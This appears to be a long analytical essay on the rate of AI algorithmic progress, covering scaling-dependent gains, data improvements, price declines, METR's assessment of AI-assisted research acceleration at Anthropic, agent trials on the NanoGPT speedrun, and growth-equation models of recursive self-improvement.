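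An improvement in the scaling exponent can look like continuing invention because its benefit grows with compute. The compute used to train notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year, so the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows by a factor of 4.1^0.328, or about 1.59, each year. Someone who compared each new model with an LSTM would therefore record about 59% annual progress even if nobody had changed the method since 2017.

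The measured rate of progress therefore depends on which architecture is used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger Transformers that add a mixture of experts, in which each piece of text passes through only part of the network. The series improves by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but its advantage over ordinary Transformers of the same generation stays at twofold, with no annual improvement.

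This probably explains much of the standard estimate. Ho and colleagues added a separate term for the Transformer, but the form of that term gave the Transformer an almost constant advantage of about sevenfold. Any further advantage that appeared as models grew would have been counted as part of the yearly trend. They also tried formulas with changing exponents, but these predicted the data about equally well, so their historical results couldn't settle the question.

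Even the 12% from other changes may include some gains that grow with scale. Most of that 12% comes from the twofold gain that Gundlach and colleagues assumed for mixtures of experts. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies that found much larger gains from this design, 7-fold at 10²² operations in one and 20-fold at 10²⁰ in the other. In both studies, the gain kept growing with computation.

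### What people count as algorithmic progress

Disagreements about the rate also arise because people count different things. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, divides them into five categories:

| Category | Examples | Byrnes's estimate of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Core learning method | Network design, rules for correcting errors | The Transformer, then less than tenfold since 2018 |
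| Longer inputs | Reading long texts without running out of memory | Probably very important, but no figure |
| Tuning to the hardware | Keeping chips busy, storing numbers less precisely | Perhaps 3- to 20-fold for a given set-up, up to a ceiling |
| Data | Experts' work, filtering, text written by stronger models | Important, but no figure |
| New kinds of training and use | Reasoning, human feedback, images, tools | Hard to express as efficiency |

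Hardware tuning can't sustain exponential growth in efficiency, because a chip can't be busy more than 100% of the time and a stored number can't take up less than one bit. Developers also have to repeat the tuning whenever they change chips or build a larger cluster, often just to keep efficiency from falling.

Byrnes suspects that some insiders count this work twice. In 2025 Dario Amodei guessed that algorithmic progress was about fourfold a year. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' capacity, then buys more chips, and usage falls to 40% because the larger cluster is harder to coordinate. Its engineers then restore usage to 60%. They could call this a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, but counting all the new chips as extra computation already includes it. Byrnes admits that he has never trained a language model, and Amodei may know of methods that no company has published. Still, the example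 shows how a company could report rapid algorithmic progress while outsiders attribute the same gains to extra chips.

As a check, Byrnes looked at nanochat, a small open project by the programmer Andrej Karpathy. It matches GPT-2, a 2019 model, on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000, and training nanochat costs $73, roughly 600 times less. Byrnes suggests a split of 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from better learning methods, 2.5-fold from tuning and 8-fold from better data. Excluding hardware, the gain is 100-fold in seven years, or about 1.9-fold a year. He didn't measure the split but chose it to show that his account could fit the total. The total itself is solid evidence of large savings at a small scale.

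### How much came from better data

Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on the same text, so their experiments couldn't detect gains from better data. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that better data was the main source of progress. Developers moved from barely filtered web pages to heavily processed text, much of it written by other models and aimed at the tasks developers cared about. Millidge adds that changes to the algorithms themselves have recently begun to matter more.

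Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested the claim directly. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one published recipe for building a model and one public collection of text. They trained models on different combinations of recipe and collection, using up to 10¹⁹ operations, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Updating only the recipe from 2019 to 2025 cut the computation needed by a factor of 3.7, while updating only the data cut it by a factor of 12.

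They describe the two gains as mostly independent, because adding a recipe effect and a data effect explains 88% of the variation in scores. However, the combined gain was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, whereas the separate gains of 3.7-fold and 12-fold would multiply to 44-fold if they were fully independent. Noise may explain some of the shortfall, but Gundlach and colleagues similarly found that improvements were worth less together than their separate gains implied.

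The balance could be different for frontier models. A small model can store little of its training text, so it benefits greatly from careful selection. A large model can make use of much poorer text, and strict filtering may leave too little to train it on. Forethought cites a paper in which filtering became less useful as computation grew, until not filtering at all worked best. Patel and Han also note that much of the work on model design made it possible to train huge models without the process breaking down, which doesn't show up as a reduction in computation in an experiment on small models.

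Most of the newer datasets in Patel and Han's study are selections from the same archive of web pages. Better filtering can keep producing gains only until developers find the best selection. They can then add new text written by experts or models, but Patel and Han didn't test how well that works.

### Catching up with an existing model

Estimates are much higher when they measure how quickly other developers can match an ability that some model already has. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, covers models from 2023 to 2025. It draws a line through the models that needed the least training computation for their level of ability at the time, and finds that the requirement fell 16- to 60-fold a year. According to Ho's review, the author's overall guess is 20-fold a year, with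 an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

Each line is based on only a few models, which can produce absurd results. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training computation. At that rate, training efficiency would improve by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, in a year.

Distillation from a larger "teacher" model also inflates the figure, because estimates of this kind usually count only the computation used to train the small model. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with about 3% of the computation used to train the teacher. Distillation can therefore greatly reduce the computation needed to match an existing model without helping anyone build a better teacher.

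In the discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a commenter accepted 16- to 26-fold as a measure of how fast the training computation needed for a given benchmark score had fallen. But the commenter thought it overstated real progress, because developers increasingly tune their models to benchmarks, test questions leak into training data, and newer models are more likely to have reasoning training. The post's author replied that reasoning training is algorithmic progress, just as the Transformer was, but acknowledged that it may reduce the computation needed for training by using more at run time. If a model needs less training but more computation per answer, the fall in training computation overstates its gain in efficiency.

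These objections lower the estimate, but it remains above the old one. In an exchange about the post, Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, agreed that threefold a year is too low for catching up. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) note in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that cheaper open models have often matched expensive ones within a year.

Ho's own best guess is that efficiency improves about tenfold a year, including gains from later training stages, with an 80% interval from twofold to 50-fold. But he finds that rate hard to explain. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a steady tenfold a year would make the newer model's methods about a million times more efficient, although the two designs are fairly similar. Comparing GPT-3 with a much newer OpenAI model that used the same amount of training computation suggests a gain of two- to fivefold a year.

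Even when training efficiency rises quickly, the best models improve more slowly. In an idealised calculation by Fogelson and colleagues, halving a model's error rate takes about 90 times as much training computation. If efficiency tripled every year and the training budget stayed fixed, halving the error rate would take about four years.

### The price of a fixed capability

Prices provide a separate record that doesn't require guessing how much computation went into training. In their study of the cost of running models, Gundlach and colleagues estimated that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell about five- to tenfold a year among the models that offered the best value.

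Part of that came from competition and cheaper chips. To reduce the effect of competition, the researchers looked only at open models. Any company can host these, so they sell for close to what they cost to run. The price of reaching a given score on GPQA Diamond with these models fell 4.6-fold a year. Dividing by the yearly improvement in chips, about 1.43-fold, leaves a 3.2-fold fall. The result for competition mathematics was almost the same.

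The estimated fall in price depends heavily on which models are included. When the researchers included all open models instead of only those offering the best value, the price on GPQA Diamond fell just 1.2-fold a year, less than improvements in chips alone would explain. They prefer the smaller group because, they argue, users choose the cheapest model that is good enough, while many developers aim for other qualities, such as speed. Prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest scores, compared with 1.7-fold for the lowest. For software repairs, the margin of error was wide enough to include no fall at all.

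Threefold a year is close to the standard estimate for pre-training, but the agreement may be a coincidence. The price study measures the cost of running a model rather than training one, and Byrnes thinks distillation explains most of the fall in price. As the largest models improve, developers use them to train better small ones, which can then do work that used to need a large model. If Byrnes is right, falling prices depend on the largest models continuing to improve. If they stopped, small models could keep improving only until they had learned most of what they could from the large ones.

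### Steady progress or separate gains?

The pre-training record looks more like a few separate gains than a steady process. Measured on a logarithmic scale, the Transformer and the better balance between model size and training data account for 88% of the improvement that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct. The benefits of these two changes emerged over many years as training budgets grew. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, converts the 2.6-fold gain from everything else into about 9% a year.

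The steady part is probably larger than 9%, since that figure leaves out data. Byrnes's estimate for learning methods since 2018 is about 30% a year, and Patel and Han's for methods and data together is 57% a year at small scale. These gains are real and repeatable, but much slower than the threefold a year that many forecasts assume.

A straight line on the plot is therefore weak evidence that new methods will keep appearing at a steady rate. A method whose advantage grows with scale may also look unimpressive until a company with a large budget tries it.

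The same distinction could determine how long gains from reinforcement learning last. If this training acts as a fixed multiplier, its benefit will stop growing once developers have fully adopted it. If its benefit grows with scale, as the Transformer's did, it could keep adding to progress for years without a successor, provided budgets keep rising. Forethought thinks the second is more likely because small models often succeed too rarely to learn from this training. Khatri and colleagues also found higher ceilings for larger models, which supports this view. But nobody has published a curve for reinforcement learning like the one comparing Transformers with LSTMs. Measuring one would be difficult because the result also depends on the earlier pre-training and data.

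Better data can also make training more efficient. Ho observes that models improved in the year before his review even though training computation grew little, which better data explains more easily than gains that depend on scale do. The supply of web text is finite, but developers can keep building new reinforcement learning tasks for as long as they can afford to.

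## AI-assisted research as a source of new gains

Past gains in pre-training came from a few large advances, which people found years apart. If AI speeds up the search for such advances, developers might replace each one-time gain before it runs out. Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as before, and METR credits most of the current speed-up to AI assistance. But in public tests, agents working alone have invented little, so the faster pace still depends on people to decide what to try.

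### How faster research could feed on itself

To find a better training method, a team has to think of an idea, write the code, run an experiment, read the results and decide what to try next. Most ideas fail. Two prolific contributors to a public contest to train models quickly told METR that they spent much of their time on dead ends, and that ideas that worked were usually quick to implement.

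Coding agents reduce the time researchers spend on ideas that fail. Suppose one idea in 20 works, and each idea takes a researcher 20 hours, including four to think of it and judge the result. Finding one improvement then takes 400 hours on average. If an agent cuts the other 16 hours to one, each idea takes five hours and an improvement takes 100. The researcher finds improvements four times as fast, even though the agent contributes no ideas. Even a perfect coding agent couldn't raise the speed more than fivefold, because the researcher would still spend four hours on every idea.

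An agent that never got better would raise the pace of research once. The pace would then stay at that level, or fall back if good ideas became harder to find. The gain becomes self-reinforcing when the improvements produce a better agent, which takes over part of the remaining four hours and helps to find the next improvement sooner. This can fail if the new methods don't make agents better at research, or if a researcher who writes four times as many experiments doesn't have enough chips to run them.

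### The jump at Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 many people wondered whether this process had begun. On Anthropic's version of the capabilities index (AECI), Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 153 in February and Claude Mythos Preview scored about 161 two months later. The company's models had previously gained about 15.5 points a year, so this gain of about 8 points would have taken roughly half a year at the earlier rate.

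Anthropic estimated the new pace by fitting one line to its older models and another to its recent ones. Starting the second line at Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) gives a rise of 28.8 points a year, 1.9 times the earlier rate. Starting it at Opus 4.6 gives 67.4, or 4.3 times the earlier rate, but that figure covers only two months, so it mostly reflects the jump itself.

In its system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to "human research, not AI assistance". It had interviewed the people involved, who had made the advances without significant help from the weaker models available at the time. Anthropic called this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it could least substantiate in public, because the details were sensitive.

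Extra computation may have contributed too. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, guessed that Anthropic had used about 10²⁷ operations to train Mythos Preview, and that larger or better pre-training explained much of the gain. Leaked information suggested that the model belonged to a new tier, larger than the Opus series. If an unusually large model caused the jump, progress should have returned to its usual pace once computation was back on trend.

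Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7 nine days later, and its score fitted that explanation because it lay on the old trend. But 10²⁷ operations is about what one would expect for that date from the industry's long-run growth. Only Anthropic's own use of computing power could have been unusually high, and the company had published too little for outsiders to check.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

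Later models, including some that Anthropic hadn't released, allowed a better test. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data to learn how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They published their findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for internal models, figures on training computation, and a history of efficiency improvements in pre-training and reinforcement learning. METR also saw staff numbers, code output, spending on agents, and documents about research that agents had done by themselves. It interviewed about 15 employees and often met the two it thought knew most about measuring the speed-up from AI. But *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR didn't have unrestricted access to the company's systems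 or its unreleased models, and that Anthropic withheld a few items as too sensitive.

METR found that AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The data included three unreleased models, whose training ended in July, in August or September, and in September or October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Anthropic's earlier estimate, which excluded the newest models, was 1.7, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). After weighing the other evidence, most of the METR staff on the project settled on a doubling of the growth rate, but wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

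By a rough calculation, the jump at Mythos Preview explains roughly two-fifths of Anthropic's extra growth, and the rest came from other models. The jump put Anthropic about 5 points above its old trend of 15.5 points a year. With that jump alone, the company would have gained about 21 points in the year to October 2026, or 1.35 times the usual amount. It actually gained about 29 points, or 1.9 times the usual amount.

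METR is confident that faster growth in training computation didn't cause the acceleration. Anthropic used more computation each year, but it had also done so during the slower period. Rodriguez explains that a hiring spree, a store of new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but couldn't have kept it going for so long.

METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance caused about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026. If that share applies to the extra growth, Anthropic's pace without AI would have been about 1.2 times the old rate instead of 1.9. METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's contribution grew over time. This agrees with Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview, in which people made the early advances with little help from AI.

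The investigators also looked for anything that would stop progress during the next 12 months and found no significant bottleneck in algorithms, data, or computation for training and experiments. They aren't confident in that finding because their understanding of these limits changed several times as they received more information.

The result surprised METR, whose staff had expected diminishing returns and the need for ever more computation to make a large acceleration unlikely. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. It is therefore hard to argue that the investigators found what they hoped to find.

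### Reasons to doubt the estimate

Outsiders can't check most of the case. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. The public version includes the AECI trend but not the reasoning behind the 80% share or the analysis of bottlenecks. METR says much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

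Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). McCandlish argued that details about what drove the speed-up would help other companies go faster, but accepted that withholding them made METR's work harder to check. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it access and free use of their models.

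The speed-up that outsiders can see depends on how the data are analysed. Lorica notes that different ways of treating the benchmarks gave accelerations from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers. The lower figure may partly reflect a slow baseline at Anthropic, as METR lists the company's unusually low growth between 2023 and 2025 among the ways it may have overestimated the speed-up. If a more normal pace had been 20 points a year, the same recent growth would be an acceleration of about 1.5 times.

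AECI also mostly covers tasks with checkable answers, so its growth could overstate progress on other work. METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks for this reason. But METR also saw signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and AECI had at times understated the growth in models' real-world effects.

Anthropic's position changed quickly during the autumn. Its safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration, at which AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress. In August the company reported that AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not twice as fast, according to Benzinga (2026). It had become less confident in that judgement because its models were close to the maximum score on its most concrete tests. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report,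 found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

On 2 November Anthropic told investors that it might soon meet its definition of dramatic acceleration, based on what it expected from future models. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic підійшов дуже близько до створення самозбудованого ШІ* that it also admitted it had detected past accelerations only after they had happened. Eight days later, Anthropic treated the definition as met in an updated filing, according to Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*. The filing and METR's result rest on the same internal data, so the filing doesn't independently confirm the result. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

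### What staff productivity implies

Anthropic's employees report gains much larger than a doubling. In an optional poll about Mythos Preview, 130 technical staff estimated that they were about four times as productive as they would have been without AI. By October, staff using the strongest internal model estimated about 12 times on average, twice the figure for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

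METR considers these answers very weak evidence. People gave them quickly, and one person's productivity isn't the same as a company's progress. The poll about Mythos Preview also offered fixed options and a worked example, either of which could have influenced the answers. In an early 2025 METR trial, programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

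The fourfold figure drew immediate objections. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked Anthropic to publish the question, say how long people had spent on it, and state what the company believed. Greenblatt guessed, with low confidence, that AI made researchers' work about 1.55 times as fast. In May, METR (2026) also criticised a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its sample size and framing. In a larger survey by METR (2026), people in various technical jobs typically estimated that AI had about doubled the value they produced in March 2026.

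Code output gives a measure that doesn't depend on anyone's impressions. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reported that its engineers were producing eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021 to 2025. Thomas Kwa of METR used a standard economic formula to estimate what this means for research:

U = M^β

U is the factor by which a researcher's total output rises, M is the factor by which code output rises, and β is the share of working time spent coding before AI. If researchers spent half their time coding (β = 0.5), an eightfold rise in code output (M = 8) makes them 2.83 times as productive (U = 2.83). This assumes AI helps only with coding.

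The estimated rise in overall productivity hardly changes if extra code is a better or worse substitute for other work. If it is a poor substitute, researchers will have moved their time away from coding, so producing eight times as much code means that each hour of coding became about 23 times as productive. Overall productivity then rises 2.75-fold. If it is a good substitute, they will have spent more time coding, so each hour became only about five times as productive, and overall productivity rises 2.91-fold.

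The quality of the code matters more. AI may need more lines than a person to do the same thing. In METR's 2025 trial, programmers using AI wrote roughly 1.8 times as much code per task, though with a wide margin of error. Correcting for this extra code lowers the estimated speed-up to about twofold. People also use AI to write minor tools they would not have written by hand. Kwa's central estimate of the speed-up is about 2.5-fold, though not everyone at METR agrees.

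Faster researchers don't speed up a company's progress by the same factor, because they also need computation for experiments. Kwa cites a formula of Greenblatt's:

S = L^0.55 × C^0.45

S is the speed-up in research and development, L is the speed-up in researchers' work, and C is the factor by which computation for experiments increases. If that computation doesn't increase (C = 1), a 2.83-fold speed-up in researchers' work speeds up research as a whole 1.77-fold. Doubling the pace of research would then take a 3.5-fold speed-up in researchers' work.

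Progress in overall capabilities is even harder to speed up, because it also depends on the computation used in training. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much more research work it would take to double the pace of overall progress. Suppose better methods and extra computation used to contribute equally. If computation keeps growing at the same rate, methods must improve three times as fast to double the total. If researchers' work and experiments matter equally in finding those methods, tripling the pace takes nine times as much work (3²). Cotra's range is four to nine times, which she raises to about ten because several months of faster progress have used up the easier ideas.

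These are the speed-ups in researchers' work that each estimate requires for a doubling:

| Estimate | What doubles | Speed-up needed |
|---|---|---|
| Kwa | Pace of research and development | 3.5-fold |
| Cotra | Pace of overall progress | About 10-fold |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Pace of overall progress | About 40-fold |

Cotra notes that the tenfold figure is close to the 12-fold productivity that staff reported in October. But by Anthropic's April conversion, 12-fold productivity would fall far short of a doubling. Staff reports therefore can't confirm METR's estimate until someone establishes how much researchers' work contributes to progress. If that conversion was right, the company either sped up for other reasons or underestimated how much AI was helping.

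In Cotra's calculation, AI has to multiply human researchers' work by more each year just to sustain the faster pace of progress, because the number of researchers grows at about the old rate. Anthropic's code output was 2.5 times its old level at the end of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and eight times in the second. Output therefore grew by a smaller factor in the second quarter than in the first.

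### Can agents invent on their own?

METR used the NanoGPT speedrun to measure the monetary value of agents' research. The speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors set 82 records and cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. Some of their ideas also work at a far larger scale. Muon, a new method for updating a network's weights during training, began in the speedrun, and developers later used it to train Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

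METR defines an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which the agent and human researchers would achieve the same improvement. Below it, the agent is the better investment. Interviews with two leading contributors suggested that people need about 16 hours of work to cut the training time by 1%. At $150 an hour this costs $2,400, which METR rounds to $2,500. If g(x) is an agent's improvement in percent after spending x dollars, its horizon H is the point where

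g(H) = H / 2,500

METR ran six models as agents, giving each up to $10,000 to spend over five days and 32 chips for experiments. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a final improvement of about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 reached about 1%. By METR's estimate of human costs, spending $10,000 on people would have produced a 4% improvement.

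The horizon depends heavily on that estimate:

| Human cost of a 1% improvement | Opus 4.8's horizon | GPT-5.5's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Two interviews are weak evidence for choosing a row, and METR suspects it underestimated the human effort. Contributors rarely count the time they spend thinking about or discussing ideas, and one recalled spending about 500 hours on this in a year. The agents also started from a version that already contained some improvements found by AI, which probably left fewer for them to find. Experiments made up 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs, so a better scaffold could have saved money, but METR doubts it would have increased the final improvement much.

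The contest's maintainer would have accepted about 60% of Opus 4.8's improvement and half of GPT-5.5's. Some of the rejected changes were tuned so closely to the contest's target that they would break in other conditions. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 versions of the program, most of them small adjustments to the same few settings. But it also timed the training steps, found that loading the data was slow, and rewrote that part. The maintainer considered this the best idea of the batch.

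METR explains this pattern by comparing it to picking apples. Agents can reach only the low branches, so they make the easy improvements quickly and then stall. Running the same agent again doesn't double the gains, because the first run has already made the improvements that the agent can find. Each model therefore provides a one-time gain on any one problem.

However, a stronger model can achieve more. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 found nothing that held up, while models released within the following year found real improvements, and their gains kept growing as spending rose into the thousands of dollars. Such gains can recur as long as each new model finds improvements that the last one couldn't. The trial didn't include Anthropic's unreleased models of autumn 2026, which may do better still.

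### Public records of discovery

If AI were making research much faster everywhere, the rate of published discoveries should have risen. METR gathered as many such records as it could find and looked for a change around January 2026. The results varied widely between fields:

| Field | Example | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Software vulnerabilities | Flaws found in the program cURL rose from 9 in all of 2025 to 36 by late June 2026 | Sharp |
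| Mathematics | New papers in combinatorics rose from 377 in January 2026 to 743 in July | Some, but hard to measure |
| Optimisation | The chess program Stockfish still gained about 50 rating points a year | None clear |

The optimisation records matter most here, because making an algorithm more efficient is close to what AI developers do. METR examined seven, including file compression, matrix multiplication, the NanoGPT speedrun and a contest to train an image classifier quickly. AI systems set the latest acknowledged record in the image contest, with a cut of about 23%, and contributed five records to NanoGPT. Progress did not clearly speed up in either series. METR calls this a puzzle, because a January study had reported that a simple model improved on the best known result for every problem tested, at trivial cost.

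Several of the seven could hardly have shown an acceleration. The compression record hasn't changed since October 2023, and the figures for Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, come from yearly releases that end in 2025. NanoGPT, the image contest and Stockfish are better evidence because people improve them often. The NanoGPT speedrun did progress more steadily after September 2025, and some contributors may have used AI without reporting it.

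METR suggests spending could explain part of the difference between fields, because companies have paid for a lot of AI work on vulnerabilities. Optimisation may also be harder for language models. Secrecy is a third possible explanation, because AI companies have a strong reason to keep efficient training methods to themselves, and Anthropic deliberately limits how much Claude Fable 5 helps outsiders with frontier model development.

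A few company announcements show that AI can make useful improvements inside companies. Google's AlphaEvolve system sped up one important calculation in Gemini's training by 23%, which reduced total training time by 1%. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had launched and monitored a training run that improved the efficiency of text generation by more than 15%. Companies choose which successes to announce, so these examples don't show how often AI makes such improvements.

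The public records are therefore evidence against a large acceleration across all research, but they can't rule out the acceleration METR found at Anthropic. Google reported no significant end-to-end acceleration of its own AI research, so the effect may not be general even among the leading developers.

### Assistance without invention

The strong results at Anthropic can be reconciled with the weak results of unaided agents. Anthropic told METR that AI speeds up its research mainly by assisting people, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. McCandlish summarised METR's view as saying that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. In April, Anthropic had said the speedup was mostly in engineering rather than research judgement.

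The NanoGPT trial tested only agents working alone. METR expects a person with an agent to do better than either alone, and considers an experiment on such pairs well worth doing, though difficult to organise. The speedrun may also be a poor test of how much agents help researchers, because its program is small and an experiment takes about two minutes, so progress is limited more by ideas than by engineering. At a large developer, testing one idea can require a lot of new code and days of monitoring, and an agent can take over much of that work.

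Research can produce large gains without original ideas. METR classified the first 77 records in the speedrun by how original they were. Shallow and moderate contributions made training about 21 times faster, and the deeper ones made it about 1.5 times faster again. At the time, AI agents shared the credit for four records, none of them deep. One agent discovered that the program had been ignoring a setting for months, which no person had noticed. Four records are too few to show that agents' ideas are shallower than those of recent human contributors.

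Much of the shallow progress came early, when contributors copied techniques already published elsewhere. A developer at the frontier has fewer left to copy. It can still make many small improvements, and fifty gains of 1% would make training about 1.6 times as efficient if they all compounded. But the largest recorded gains in pre-training efficiency came from the Transformer and a better balance between model size and data, and nobody has yet shown that an agent can find a change of that size by itself.

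At one company, AI assistance has so far sustained a faster pace for about a year, across several models. That is longer than a single new tool or method would explain, but short compared with the time developers took to phase in reinforcement learning. People also still do some of the work, and in the earlier example they spent four of every 20 hours choosing ideas and judging results. As long as people do that part, better coding agents can make the work at most five times faster. If agents took over some of those four hours, that would therefore be stronger evidence of a self-reinforcing gain than another rise in the amount of code.

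## Diminishing returns and what forecasts assume about them

AI can keep speeding up AI research only if each improvement adds research effort faster than further improvements become harder to find. Judging by the public figures from 2026, this probably isn't happening yet, but some plausible estimates give the opposite result. Forecasters make different assumptions about this, and they expect AI research to be automated anywhere from 2027 to the 2030s or later.

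### The growth equation

Economists often describe research with a model that Charles Jones proposed in 1995. Applied to AI, it is

dA/dt = k × R^λ × A^(1−β)

A is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers need half as much training computation for the same result, and dA/dt is how fast it rises. R is research effort, including people, AI agents and experiments. The exponent λ sets how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the rate of progress; a lower value means some of the extra work is duplicated. β sets how quickly ideas become harder to find, and k is a constant.

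Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

g = k × R^λ / A^β

More effort raises the growth rate, while past progress lowers it if β is positive. For g to stay constant, R^λ and A^β must grow equally fast, so in the long run

growth rate of A = (λ / β) × growth rate of R

The ratio λ/β is the return to research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, put it at about 1 for AI, because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year.

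Setting λ and β to 1 gives these yearly gains in efficiency, starting from steady threefold growth:

| Research effort | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps tripling every year | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Doubles overnight, then keeps tripling | 5 | 3.4 | 3.1 | 3.0 |
| Stops growing | 2.1 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

The overnight doubling raises growth for one year, and then growth returns to its old rate. Efficiency is then twice as high as it would have been, which keeps it permanently about seven and a half months ahead. A tool that doubles every researcher's output once therefore gives a one-time gain, even if researchers use it forever.

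The last row shows how much the old pace depended on hiring and buying chips. Other industries, from farming to semiconductors, have also needed more and more research to keep growing steadily.

### When improvements add to research effort

Better methods use up ideas, but they also produce stronger models that can do more of the research. Suppose a company stops adding people and chips, and λ and β are still 1. Each doubling of efficiency then makes further progress twice as hard, so the pace holds only if research effort doubles too. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next four take this many months:

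| Effect of each doubling on research effort | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as much | 16 | 21 | 28 | 38 |
| Twice as much | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2.5 times as much | 9.6 | 7.7 | 6.1 | 4.9 |

In the top row, progress slows but never stops. In the bottom row, each doubling takes a fifth less time than the one before, so the equation implies infinitely many doublings within five years, though some physical limit would intervene first. Cunningham and colleagues call the bottom case self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI keeps speeding up its own progress without growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs.

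The paper uses Epoch AI's capabilities index to find out which row of the table is closest to reality. Judging from past models, doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. If the return to research is 1, acceleration sustains itself when each extra point raises research effort by at least 15%.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers. Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold gain in productivity. Over 16 points, that is about 9% per point, compounded, or roughly 1.5 times the effort for each doubling of efficiency, as in the top row.

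The true figure could be much lower. Greenblatt's guess of a 1.55-fold speed-up would give only 3% per point. But the threshold could also be lower. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, which is Ho's best guess, the return to research is about 2.1. Each doubling would then need to raise effort only 1.4-fold, so the reported 1.5-fold increase would be enough.

Cunningham and colleagues also expect each point to add more effort as models improve, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Anthropic's later surveys don't clearly show this. Heavy users of its coding tool reported a 1.25-fold gain with Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to the AI Futures Project, and by October 2026 staff reported a gain of about 12-fold with the strongest internal model. The company's models improved by roughly 30 points between the two surveys, so the reported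 gain again grew by about 8% per point. This comparison is rough because the surveys asked different people.

A feedback loop that can't sustain itself can still speed up progress considerably. At 9% per point, each unit of progress adds enough effort to produce another 0.56 units. Those lead to 0.32 more, and so on, for a total of 1 / (1 − 0.56), or about 2.3. If staff and chips kept growing at their old rates, progress would settle at about 2.3 times its old pace. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled is therefore compatible with a loop well below the threshold.

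### Why experiments could hold research back

Agents can supply more labour but not the chips researchers need to test ideas. Greenblatt's formula in the previous section allows for this by giving labour an exponent of 0.55 and computation for experiments an exponent of 0.45. Another estimate of the labour exponent, for OpenAI, is 0.67. With that value and constant computation, research effort rises 4.7-fold if labour grows tenfold and about 22-fold if it grows a hundredfold.

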